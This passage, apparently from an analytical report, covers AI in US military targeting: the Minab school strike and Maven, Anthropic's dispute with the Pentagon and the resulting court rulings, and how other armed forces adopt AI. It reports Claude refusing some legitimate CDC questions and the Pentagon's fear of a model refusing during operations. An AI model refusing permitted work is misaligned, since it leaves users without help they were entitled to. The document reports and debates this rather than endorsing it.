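Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had given Maven outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, took a similar view, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. He told Military Times that it was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates and that the main problem was how close the school was to a military object.

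Palantir has also denied responsibility. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that supplying the data and spotting flaws in the intelligence were not the company's job, and that nothing showed its software had been at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

The error probably began with the classification in the database, which Maven did not create. A planner with a paper map and the same database could have made the same mistake. But the officials in the inquiry also blamed an overreliance on AI. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it's unclear why. A reviewer who thinks the software has already checked the age of a record has less reason to check it. People apparently relied on a check that the software did not perform, which differs from the experiments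 on automation bias, where people accepted wrong advice that they could see.

The two people who knew the contracts said that users of tools like Maven often understand the tools differently from how the contracts describe them. This is unsurprising, since an analyst who uses a program every day is unlikely ever to see its contract. Showing on the screen when someone last verified the target would have done more to prevent the misunderstanding than a contract clause about who is responsible for data.

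Maven may also have contributed by speeding up targeting. Without the software, Central Command would have had to propose fewer targets, take longer or use many more people. If planners had proposed fewer targets, they might have left out the Minab site, but they might also have kept it because the Guard's navy was such a high priority. Nobody can say whether the strike would have happened without Maven.

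After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. The person gave no number, and it is unclear how many real errors the features miss or how many false alarms they raise.

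Checks on database records would be most useful if they compared each record with evidence from elsewhere, such as a recent satellite image that shows a playground. A check limited to the main database would not have flagged the Minab entry. Now that Maven has a feature that checks records, reviewers have more reason to expect warnings, so they may be less careful when none appears.

The military expanded Maven without waiting for the inquiry. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven a program of record, which gives it a more secure place in the Pentagon's budget. He also pushed all branches to adopt it by September.

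### Which failures could an objection have stopped?

The analyst's remarks in 2019 were the best chance to prevent the strike. There was no war or deadline, and correcting the database entry might have taken an afternoon. In the Patriot case, the Army had the testers' findings and did too little about them. The Minab warning was also in writing, but it apparently never reached the people who chose the target. The analyst may well have assumed that someone would act on it. A record of objections is useful only if someone is required to take each objection to the official who decides.

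Nobody seems to have doubted the target itself in February 2026, so any objection would have had to be about the schedule. A planner could have warned that there was no time to check whether the records were current. Looking at recent satellite images of 1,000 targets, at half an hour each, takes 500 hours, or ten hours for 50 analysts. If Central Command could not spare 50 analysts, it could have postponed strikes on the targets that had gone longest without verification.

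If the strike had been delayed, the staff of a real headquarters might have left once the war began, but the building would still have been there the next day. A delay matters much more for a missile launcher, which can drive away or fire.

An officer could also have pointed out that no civilian harm specialist had seen the list. But no rule required a specialist to sign off on it, so the officer would have been asking busy people to do something optional. A mandatory review would have made this objection much easier to raise. It would also have forced Central Command to notice that its civilian harm team had only one person.

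Someone who knew Maven's limits would have been the most natural person to object to how it was used. Palantir employees, some of them former senior military officials, work at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. Any of them could perhaps have told the planners that Maven did not check for outdated records. But it isn't known whether anyone asked them, or whether they knew what the planners expected.

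An objection was practically impossible at launch, because a launch crew works from coordinates and cannot be expected to know what is at the target. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said at a panel in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or an engineer. That principle gives commanders a reason to ask how old their intelligence is, but it would have been little help to a commander who trusted the database and did not know that the 2019 remarks existed.

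### What Congress has asked and done

In March, 46 Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about the strike, and more than 120 House Democrats followed on March 12. The House members asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the target. People did review it, so Congress also needs to know what evidence they looked at.

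The Pentagon began its full inquiry that month, and Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in June, senators added a provision to the annual defense bill to limit Hegseth's travel spending until the department releases information about its operations. A month later, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. That delay could matter beyond this case, since other buildings may have similarly outdated entries.

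Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The known facts about Minab support their view. Another approval based on the same record probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, but checking a recent photograph might have.

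By October, officials were saying the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth on October 8 about civilian casualties in Iran, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful". Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, said the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

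The House version of the defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days after it is completed. The Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so the 30 days would not begin until it decides the work is finished. A fixed deadline would be harder to avoid. In November, House Republicans were trying to remove the limits on Hegseth's travel from the final bill, according to London Business News' *‘Shield Trump, abandon Ukraine’*, citing NBC. Negotiators expected to finish the text in the first week of December.

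Members of Congress have also had trouble seeing the war for themselves. A Pentagon memo of March 3 required Hegseth's personal approval for any support of their trips to Central Command's region, 72news.ru reports. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, could not visit the Al Udeid base in Qatar, and the Pentagon also turned down Joni Ernst, a Republican. Congress mostly received totals instead, such as 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks, in which the school in Minab would be counted like any other target.

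On November 10, the House voted 211 to 204 to refer Thomas Massie's resolution to impeach Hegseth to committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Among many other things, the resolution accused Hegseth of ignoring laws meant to reduce civilian casualties, and it cited the cuts to civilian protection before the strike on the school. Massie was the only Republican to vote against the referral. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their committee chairs could then try to subpoena the report even if the Pentagon still calls it unfinished.

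## What happens when the company that supplies the AI objects?

When reporters asked Palantir about Minab, it answered that checking the intelligence was not its job. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside the same software, had spent months telling the Pentagon that Claude was unfit for certain jobs. On February 27, 2026, the day before the strike, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. No public evidence connects the order to the strike. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a supplier objecting to how the military might use its AI. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could punish the company as a security risk.

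### How a supplier can limit the use of its AI

The simplest limit a supplier can set is a usage policy, a list of things customers promise not to do with a model. The supplier can also negotiate separate contract terms with one customer. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Such promises depend on the customer's honesty. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

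A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works even when nobody from the company is watching. But a model can't easily tell a public health scientist from a terrorist. In 2025 Claude refused some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

Finally, a supplier can withdraw its service. It can cut off an ordinary online account within minutes, but Anthropic supplies the Pentagon with a finished model and can't alter it or shut it down afterwards. Anthropic could only decline to supply the next model, which would take longer to affect the Pentagon, but the threat matters to a department that wants new models within 30 days of release.

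A supplier that signs a contract with the "any lawful use" clause lets the Pentagon use its AI for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. In a January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every contract for AI services, under a heading that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The clause alone doesn't change the model, which could still refuse requests the supplier trained it to refuse, unless the contract also requires the supplier to remove those refusals.

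The law allows many uses of AI that a supplier might object to. No US statute bans autonomous weapons. A supplier may sign a contract because it trusts the Pentagon's senior review of these weapons, and the Pentagon may change that review a year later. Surveillance law also has gaps. An agency may lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about a person that no analyst would have had time to combine, but a language model could combine them in seconds.

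### From contract talks to an ultimatum

Anthropic was already supplying the military when the dispute began. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and Anthropic held one of the AI agreements that the Pentagon signed in July 2025.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

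Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's limits on Claude in a series of emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that surveillance law did not account for AI, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In January he told Michael that the limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

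Michael thought Anthropic was trying to insert itself into military decisions. He later testified that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If they proposed this, it was a bad idea, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer a call.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael has identified no attempt to stop it. The executive may only have been curious, but a commander could reasonably worry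 about a supplier that asks such questions during a war.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive contracts, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

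Amodei publicly refused on February 26. Trump announced his ban the next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon in a post to make the designation, and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that this would set a "dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government".

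The paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed a four-page memo on March 2, Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates the order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives March 6.

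It is less clear when the contract itself ended. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and the judge attributed this to her earlier order suspending the ban.

### Two courts and two laws

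The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. One case went to Judge Rita Lin at the federal district court in San Francisco. The other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, California | Suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's wider boycott and the first designation |
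| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation, but sped up the case |
| August 27 | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and found the first designation unlawful |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

The statute in the California case, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously tamper with a system. Lin found that a company does neither by openly stating its limits during contract talks. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond first. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company.

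Michael's reasons had also changed during the case. On March 17 he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of future updates. This is a better argument, because even though the Pentagon tests each new model before use, tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. But the argument applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the remaining reason was a lack of trust in Anthropic.

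The D.C. Circuit considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates how Claude functions by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law covers such manipulation. He accepted that the company meant well, but the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an AP report carried by myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

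The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a battle. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether this fear was reasonable. The majority thought the Pentagon could act on it. The court relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had given similar evidence much less weight. In her account, Claude refused because the CDC was using the wrong version, and Anthropic soon dealt with the refusals.

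Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

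Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, while the rest of the government may keep using it. By April, some agencies had started using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was among them, according to press reports that Lin cited.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C.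 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a decision. The government's appeal of Lin's first order had also been on hold while the appeals court in San Francisco waited for the D.C. Circuit.

The September ruling has made it riskier for a supplier to object openly. A company that trains a limit into its model and tells the Pentagon about it has supplied the main evidence for its own exclusion. Its competitors' models also refuse some requests. A cautious lawyer might now advise a company to describe its models' limits more vaguely, which would leave commanders knowing less about the software they use.

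### What the other suppliers accepted

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. The parts it published allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so this limit may shrink if the Pentagon relaxes its policy. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

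OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place, and involve employees with security clearances. Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked, though he wasn't neutral, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI. Safety software that the supplier controls could restrict the Pentagon more than Anthropic's usage policy did, because Anthropic had no way to enforce its policy. That depends largely on who can change the software's settings, which is unclear from the published extracts.

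xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February. Google followed in April, according to press reports. Its agreement reportedly states that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If these reports are accurate, the sentence about intended use works like a warning label that the customer may ignore.

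On May 1 the Pentagon announced a wider list of companies whose technology it would use on classified networks. The list included SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, as well as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that develops open models. Anthropic was not on it. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", but they supply different things. Nvidia and Reflection offer open models, which a customer can run and modify on its own machines because it receives the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A supplier has hardly any control over how an open model is used once it has handed over the weights.

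### Protests by employees

Some employees at these companies supported Anthropic. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in February asking their employers to hold to the same two limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the Pentagon agreement. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work.

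Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit in March, in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI warned that punishing the company would "chill" professional debate among those who best understand the technology. That matters for safety as well as free speech, because an engineer who has seen a model invent coordinates is more likely to write it down if the company isn't afraid that the Pentagon will treat the note as disloyalty.

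The protests don't seem to have stopped any of the agreements, although public criticism may have helped change OpenAI's wording. Employees had more success in 2018, when thousands of Google staff objected to its work on Project Maven and the company decided not to renew the contract. Maven continued with other suppliers, so Google's withdrawal spared its employees from taking part but didn't keep AI out of targeting.

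### Who should decide?

The first argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war or ban a weapon, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. The second is that a supplier sees only a small part of an operation. The third is that if five suppliers each had their own rules on surveillance and weapons, a planning team would have to work out which rules applied before using each tool. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

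Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that some uses are beyond what today's technology can do safely. An elected government's authority to fight a war in winter doesn't affect whether an engine will start at minus 40. The company that built the engine probably knows more about that than the buyer, who would be foolish to ignore what the company says.

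The difficulty is that Anthropic raised both kinds of objection at once. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, which the Pentagon could test. For example, testers could give Claude a thousand recorded drone approaches and count how often it mistook a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. If it did well enough, the objection should lapse. Its objection to surveillance was mainly ethical, and Anthropic would presumably object even more if Claude became perfect at compiling files on Americans. A government has a much stronger claim to overrule a company on the ethical objection than on the reliability one, provided that Congress and the courts are doing their part.

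Anthropic made the two objections harder to separate by also saying that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". An official who reads that may conclude that no test result would change the company's mind. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause also treats both objections alike, and it covers lawful uses whether or not the model can actually perform them. A contract could keep the clause and add a list of tasks for which the supplier has found the model unreliable, with the tests that would take a task off the list. The Pentagon would keep the final decision, but a commander who overruled the supplier's warning would do so knowingly.

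Suppliers' warnings deserve some skepticism because a company can exaggerate a danger to protect its reputation. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen during the dispute. But suppliers usually have more reason to oversell their products than to criticize them. Anthropic expected the ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company that keeps warning despite a potential loss that large probably believes what it says, though it may still be wrong.

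Two of the judges who ruled against Anthropic voiced much the same doubt about the technology. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said at the hearing, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but it is an equally good reason to keep any such model away from autonomous weapons until somebody has tested it there. Buying from a different company would not resolve the doubt.

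### One supplier or several?

Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised his concerns. How much their silence proves depends on what they risk by speaking up. Suppose four other suppliers all know that their models share the fault Anthropic described. If each has an 80 percent chance of saying so, all four would stay silent only 0.16 percent of the time (0.2^4), so their silence would be strong evidence that the fault doesn't exist. If fear of losing the contract cuts each one's chance of speaking to 20 percent, all four would stay silent 41 percent of the time (0.8^4), and their silence would be very weak evidence. The ban on Anthropic has probably made other vendors less likely to speak up, which makes their silence weaker evidence.

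Having several suppliers also weakens a warning from any one of them. When only one company could provide a model for classified work, the Pentagon had to negotiate with it. With seven or more on the list, an official can replace a supplier that objects with one that doesn't. The new model may have the same fault, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. It also needs its own tests.

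But having several suppliers can make a warning easier to check and act on. Testers can run the same thousand drone approaches through every model. If only one fails, the problem is that product, and the Pentagon can drop it without giving up the capability, which would have been much harder when it had only one model. If all of them fail, the company that objected was right about the technology in general. Even a mechanic with three chatbots on GenAI.mil can ask each for the same torque setting and check the manual when they disagree.

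This benefit depends on someone running the comparison and being free to report the results, which has become less likely since the cuts to the Pentagon's test office. Without such tests, having more suppliers mostly makes it easier to find one that will not object.

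## How do other armed forces handle the same pressure?

Israel, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, NATO and China also want military AI quickly, but they differ in who orders adoption and in what a person with doubts can do. A Ukrainian unit can stop using a drone that doesn't work. In Britain, a named senior officer has to accept the risk before an organization takes over an AI system. The doubts of some Israeli intelligence officers are public only because the officers spoke to a journalist.

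| | Who orders adoption | Who can object | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Army and intelligence commanders | Lawyers and senior officers, by the army's account | Officers reported very short checks and frequent errors, and the army disputes their account |
| Ukraine | The government for shared software, units for many drones | Users, by choosing something else | Quick changes to equipment, but few figures on errors |
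| United Kingdom | Ministers | Named officers and, on paper, staff of any rank | No published case of a stopped system |
| NATO | Allied headquarters, with the members' agreement | Member states | A fast purchase and no published evaluation |
| China | The Communist Party's military leadership | Military authors, in general terms | Almost nothing |

### Israel: 20 seconds per target

The Israeli army used at least two AI systems to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Gospel proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation by +972 Magazine with the Hebrew news site Local Call, takes its title from a former intelligence officer's description of what Gospel made possible.

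Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender* that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to use the system's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. One source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

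The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. The Independent's *Israel reportedly used ‘Lavender’ AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets* reports that the list held 37,000 people at one point. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it, though the army did not necessarily strike everyone it listed. Checking that a target was a man would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man with the same name as a fighter.

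Checking all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty people working ten hours a day could finish the longer check in less than two weeks. Ten minutes may still be too short, and those people had other work, but an army that wanted to check the names more carefully could have done so without stopping the war.

The officers described strong pressure to go faster. Commanders demanded a continuous stream of targets, according to TRT World, and +972 Magazine says the software produced more targets in a day than people could in a year. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests that the hurried reviews resulted from this pressure, automation bias and fatigue. The enthusiasm for speed predated the war. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's elite signals intelligence unit,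 published a book under a pen name about combining human and artificial intelligence. Abraham identified him as the author and reported that the book treats people as a bottleneck in finding and approving targets.

The army denies most of this. It described Lavender's output as "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say the software is only a first step, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then study each recommendation in a "target room". The army also denies that it had a policy of killing people in their homes.

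Both accounts may be partly true. Software meant to help analysts sort intelligence can become a target list when commanders want more targets and nobody requires a second source. Staff in the target room may have examined some cases closely and hurried through others. But the army has not published figures on how long the reviews took or how many targets the lawyers rejected, and those figures would support its account better than a description of the procedure.

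Commanders also knowingly accepted many civilian deaths, so a more accurate Lavender would not have settled every objection. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Even if an analyst had proved that a target was a fighter, that would not have protected the family next door.

Later evidence is more about the war as a whole than about Lavender. In August 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when the total death toll in Gaza was about 53,000. The army disputed the figures, and the database would leave out fighters the army hadn't identified by name. A month later Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after reports that Unit 8200 had stored huge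 numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Microsoft's objection had a visible effect, but it came from a supplier under public pressure and was about surveillance. No army officer is publicly known to have got the 20-second check lengthened.

### Ukraine: units that can choose something else

Ukrainian units get drones from the state, volunteers and their own workshops, and modify many of them. By 2025 they could also earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend the points on drones in an online government market. A maker whose drones keep losing their signal soon hears about it from soldiers and loses orders. The soldier who told Steckler that "we simply stop using it" was describing a way to object without anyone's approval.

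Soldiers of Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after finding that the drones crashed and missed their targets, according to the Wall Street Journal. The soldiers didn't have to persuade a program office first, as they would have in the American system. The Pentagon was still ordering more of the drones in November 2025, though they may have improved by then, and jamming in Ukraine is much heavier than on an American test range.

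Front-line users have also kept much of the automation narrow. In a common arrangement, the pilot picks a target on the video feed and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for CSIS, wrote that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Leaving the choice of target to the pilot has a practical reason as well as a moral one, since both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles and a drone that chose its own targets might attack a Ukrainian tank.

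The points reward confirmed strikes, so a unit that spends a week finding out why its software misidentifies trucks earns fewer points than one that keeps flying. This is the same problem as funding Pentagon tools according to how many logins they get, though a video of a destroyed vehicle is at least evidence of a military result.

Leaving also works only for equipment that a unit can replace. Ukraine's DELTA system gives many units a shared picture of the battlefield and has a module for planning and directing fire. If DELTA shows a friendly position in the wrong place, a brigade can't solve the problem by switching to another system, because other units would still be using DELTA.

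POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, cites a Ukrainian government claim that DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. The claim omits unsuccessful strikes. Ukraine has good reasons not to publish its failures during a war, and its government and drone makers have reasons to publicize their successes, so the evidence probably makes local choice look better than it is.

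### The United Kingdom: a targeting network and named officers

In June 2025 Britain's Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, with a first working version in 2026. The government accepted all 62 of its recommendations. The web will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services. In POST's example, a radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The system alerts a commander that a drone is close enough to confirm the sighting, then suggests the best weapon nearby. The drone provides a second source of information, which the reviewers of the school in Minab lacked.

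British ministers make much the same argument for speed as Hegseth. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Defence takes an average of 6.5 years to buy anything worth more than £20 million. It adds that the side that "learns and adapts fastest, wins". That is a better slogan than moving fast because it includes learning, and an army can't learn from faults that nobody reports.

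At first, nobody had full power to impose Britain's digital targeting network on the army, navy and air force. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* explains that Cyber and Specialist Operations Command leads the work but has "limited authority to compel" the three services. A separate procurement group handles the technology, and the teams had no dedicated money until 2027. A service that dislikes part of the plan can therefore delay it, but it can do so to protect its budget as easily as its soldiers.

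The UK government has since put more money and authority behind the targeting web. In January 2026, defense minister Pollard told Parliament that a new Defence Targeting Enterprise Office would coordinate the work (Pollard, 2026, *Military Intelligence*). The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, from June 2026, gives the Chief of the Defence Staff authority over the design of the whole force for the first time. It also allots £7.5 billion over four years to the targeting web and the digital networks that support it. Nearly £2 billion of new spending is for the web itself. The ministry's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* lists shortening the time from decision to strike as one of the web's aims.

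RUSI found no measurable goals for the web. Officials told companies they wanted more "targeting scale, pace and precision by 2030" but gave no numbers. An officer who thinks the web makes too many mistakes would have no agreed error rate to compare it with.

The rules for objecting are much more specific. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers everything from target recognition to language models in personnel offices. It excludes ordinary office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if the risk from what they produce is low. A mechanic who asked Copilot for a torque setting would raise that risk, perhaps without anyone noticing.

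Suppose the British Army wants software that finds rocket launchers in drone video. The project team first assesses how much harm the software could do and how likely that harm is. If the risk is minor or moderate, the Army itself can approve the project. A major risk goes to committees that oversee the whole Ministry of Defence. A severe or critical risk goes to the second permanent secretary, who is one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. If the risk is major or higher, the team should also record why it chose AI over an existing method.

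Each of the ministry's organizations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. When AI software passes from developers to troops, the receiving side's RAISO must "understand and accept the risk" of using it. The US safety standard requires a similar acceptance of risk, but the British requirement applies to AI handovers in general, including software that couldn't cause an explosion. The RAISO must also be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it.

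JSP 936 also requires that if a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Organizations must make people feel safe to raise problems "regardless of rank/grade". American service members have no comparable provision to cite, although the British one doesn't specify who must answer a warning or by when.

A weakness of the approval levels is that teams rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. They might rate a targeting tool's risk as severe without supervision but moderate with an officer checking each target, which would let the Army approve it without higher authorization. But if the officer spends 20 seconds on each check, the risk is again close to severe, and the file contains only the moderate rating.

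JSP 936 is also a departmental policy, so the ministry can change it without Parliament. Its cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Projects that can't meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that the ministry's ethics advisers discussed how its process for urgent purchases might need to change for AI. Urgent purchases are the hardest test for any of these rules, since a commander with troops under attack will want to skip most of them.

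*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), from the UK Ministry of Defence, is the first public account of the Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs). By October 2025, 17 organizations had a RAISO, but the paper describes the arrangement as at "a formative stage". RAISOs set up procedures and sign annual statements, but they don't test or certify systems. Some rely on experts who have other jobs, and all the RAISOs named the shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. An officer who must accept a risk without enough people to explain it may approve it without questioning it.

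The ministry also promised to strengthen the channels staff use to report concerns, which implies that it thought they needed work. Its report describes no case in which a RAISO refused, delayed or withdrew a system. Such cases may have gone unreported, since the report relies on statements by the organizations themselves, which have little reason to publicize a failed project.

More practical help came in 2026 with a handbook for people who work on the ministry's AI. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the handbook's templates for listing a model's risks and limits, and its map of who reports problems to whom, from the developers up to the RAISO. The handbook's section on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

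### NATO: Maven in six months

NATO bought its own version of Maven on March 25, 2025. The system is for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by NCIA, the agency that signed the contract. DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* reports that the purchase took six months after NATO stated what it needed, and that the alliance called it one of the fastest in its history.

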